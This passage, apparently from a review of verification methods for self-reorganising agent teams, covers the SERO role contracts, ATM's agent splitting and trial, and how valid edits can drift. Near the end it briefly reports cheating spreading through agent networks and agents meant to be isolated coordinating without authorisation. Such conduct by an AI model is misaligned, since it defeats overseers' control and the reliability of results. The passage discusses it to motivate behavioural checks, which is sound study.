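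*Formal modeling and verification of self-\* systems based on observer/controller-architectures* (Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) extends the method to systems whose components are not all known in advance. Each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others behave in certain ways. Developers can combine these guarantees into a proof about the whole system without knowing how each component works internally. The paper applies the method to a production cell and to virtual power plants. The method could also suit a delivery network with robots from many firms, but someone would still have to show that each new robot keeps its guarantee, which is difficult if a language model makes the robot's decisions.

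The 2013 paper also requires the affected agents to be quiescent before a change, meaning that they do nothing that could disrupt it. This could help with commitments that agents made under a role that is about to disappear, if designers delay the change while those commitments are open.

Other researchers verify the changes directly. Nafz and colleagues report that Giese and colleagues model a system's structure as a graph and prove that its permitted changes preserve certain safety properties, but that developers have to repeat the whole verification if they alter how the system adapts. Model checking, which explores the possible states of a model, is harder to apply when the structure keeps changing. In *A Probabilistic Model Checking Technique for the Verification of Self-Organising Emergent Systems*, Duarte, Foss and colleagues propose a version that uses probabilities. Such a method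 can show how likely a model is to behave as required, which is weaker than a proof that it always will.

### Roles with Rails: five contracts for every edit

Checks on single changes have also reached language-model teams. Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, describe SERO, a system that keeps a pool of roles and selects a small team from it for each task. Every edit to the pool has to preserve five "contracts":

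1. Capability: the pool keeps at least one role for each required kind of expertise.
2. Communication: the selected roles can exchange messages in a compatible form, and messages never travel in a circle.
3. Validation: if the system uses a step that checks draft answers, it keeps a place for a role that can do this.
4. Aggregation: one protected role gives the final answer.
5. Output protocol: the final answer has the format that the benchmark requires.

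On each training task, a controller can add a role, remove one or leave the pool unchanged. If an edit preserves the contracts, the team repeats the task with the new pool, and SERO normally keeps the edit only if the score rises. During a warm-up phase, it also keeps additions that do no harm on two of the three benchmarks. The pool stays fixed for the final test.

For olympiad problems, the initial pool has seven roles, including a physics analyst and a protected answer writer. If the controller adds a specialist in counting problems and the team then solves a problem it had just got wrong, SERO accepts the edit because it preserves the contracts and raises the score. If the controller tries to remove the physics analyst, the only role of its kind, SERO rejects the edit without testing it, even if the current problem has nothing to do with physics.

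Ge and Guo tested SERO on planning, questions about tables, and olympiad mathematics and physics. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Model | SERO | Same initial roles, never changed | Best hand-designed team | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6 | 44.1 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.8 | 39.3 | 40.5 | 36.4 |

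Role changes explain only part of SERO's lead. On planning tasks, SERO made no lasting role changes in any of its six runs with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, yet with Gemini it scored 80.7, against 70.0 for the unchanged pool. Much of this gain probably comes from its running estimate of how useful each role is, which helps decide who joins a team. Removing that estimate lowered the planning score by 10.0 points in one run. Disabling role changes in the same setting lowered it by 1.2 points, although the full system had kept no changes there either, so a gap of this size can arise without any difference in roles. Removing the protection rules lowered scores by only 1.0 to 1.6 points across the benchmarks, so the evidence that they improve scores is weak.

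The evidence that checks make the outcome more predictable is somewhat better. On planning with Qwen3, the three runs with random edits scored 19.7, 49.6 and 48.5, while SERO's runs all scored between 45.9 and 47.1. Two of the random runs beat every SERO run, but the other collapsed. Unlike SERO, the random version kept edits without testing whether they improved the score. It did protect the role that gives the final answer, but that alone did not prevent the collapse.

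### Autonomous Topology Mutation: a trial before the switch

SERO changes its roles during training, whereas *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) proposes rules for splitting an overloaded agent while it is in service. The system, ATM, calculates an overload score from six signals, including the agent's queue length, its error rate and how many kinds of action it mixes. If the score stays above a threshold for three consecutive time steps, a language model proposes two specialised agents to take over the work. A coordinator keeps the original agent's address, so others can still use it.

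The split has to meet three conditions:

1. Capability: neither new agent may have a tool or a level of trust that the original lacked.
2. State: every item in the original's memory must go to a new agent that is allowed to have it, or ATM must drop the item and log the reason. A highly sensitive item may go to only one agent.
3. Trial operation: the new team works on the next five tasks in parallel with the original agent, but users receive only the original's answers. The new team takes over if it succeeds at least as often and is either faster or exposes less sensitive information.

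In one recorded run, overload began at step 38 and triggered ATM at step 41. The language model proposed an analyst and an executor, the pair passed the trial, and they took over at step 47. If the model had proposed two agents that shared a tool, ATM would have rejected the split before the trial. ATM limits oscillation by waiting after a rejection before it tries again, and repeated failed trials lengthen the wait from five minutes to as much as an hour.

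The main experiment consisted of 720 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. On code repair, a single agent succeeded in 3.3 per cent of 60 runs, while two agents with ATM's split of the tools succeeded in 61.7 per cent. Two agents succeeded in 53.3 per cent with a random split, and in 48.3 per cent with ATM's split and divided memory. The differences between the three two-agent versions could easily be due to chance, so most of the gain seems to come from having two agents, however the tools are divided.

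Dividing the memory helped protect sensitive information. On research tasks, splitting the agent without dividing its memory doubled exposures from 0.5 to 1.0 per task, and dividing the memory brought them back to 0.5. On security tasks, exposures fell from 2.0 to zero in every split version, but this was because those versions had a filter that the single agent lacked.

All 720 runs began with the team already in its final form, so they did not test the trigger or the trial. Sidik and colleagues tested live triggering only in a simulator and in the recorded run. In a small test with real tools, the single agent and the split team both fixed simple bugs in all 15 of their attempts, but the split team took almost twice as long. The rules are clear, but there is still little evidence of how well they work in a live system.

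### Valid edits that add up to a bad organisation

Suppose nine of the ten delivery robots work north of the river and one works south, and a rule requires at least one robot on each side. Eight edits that each move one robot south would all obey the rule, but together they would leave only one robot to serve the north.

SERO shows a mild form of such drift. In its three runs on table questions with Qwen3, 14 added roles survived training, but the team used none of them in the final test. Each had passed the checks when SERO added it. A check on a single task can also easily pass a useless edit by chance. Suppose an edit has no effect, the team solves a problem half the time, and the two attempts are independent. In a quarter of cases, the old pool would fail and the new one would succeed, so SERO would keep the edit. Because SERO scores successive edits on different tasks, the argument that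 improvement must eventually stop does not apply.

Small losses can accumulate in the same way if each new team has to match only the team before it. Suppose a team succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its replacement 86 per cent. In a trial of five tasks, the replacement will do at least as well about 64 per cent of the time. After five replacements, each four points worse than the last, the success rate could be down to 70 per cent, although no single trial gave much reason for alarm. ATM does not yet split its new agents again, so this is a problem for future versions. A simple safeguard would be to also compare every new team with the original on a fixed set of tasks.

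The standard a system is compared against can also drift. An early version of ATM kept recalculating its overload threshold from all the values so far. Under sustained overload, the threshold rose with the load, so ATM never acted. Sidik and colleagues solved this by holding the threshold constant after the first 20 steps.

A rule about the whole organisation can stop some kinds of drift. If each side of the river must always have at least three robots, no sequence of valid edits can leave either side with fewer. The invariants of Nafz and colleagues work this way, but they restrict only what they cover. They are also conditions that a program can evaluate in a single state, because evaluating a condition about the future would require the program to predict what the system will do. A monitor could discover that a district has gone a day without a visit, but it could never confirm that every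 district will get a daily visit from now on.

### Valid structures that behave badly

A group can obey every rule about its structure and still do its work badly. ATM's memory rule, for example, gives a highly sensitive item to only one agent even if both need it. This split is valid, but the other agent may fail because it lacks the information. The cheating that spread through Vaid's networks of agents also required no change in roles or links. A specification may also fail to describe the real structure. The agents that METR investigated were supposed to be isolated but coordinated without authorisation, and checking their specified links would not have revealed this.

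Some tests therefore have to measure behaviour, as ATM's trial does, but a worse team can pass a short trial by chance. If the old team succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the new one only 70 per cent, the new team will do at least as well in about a third of five-task trials. With 50 tasks, this happens only about 1 per cent of the time. But a longer trial also delays every useful change, and if conditions change quickly, the new structure may be out of date by the time it passes.
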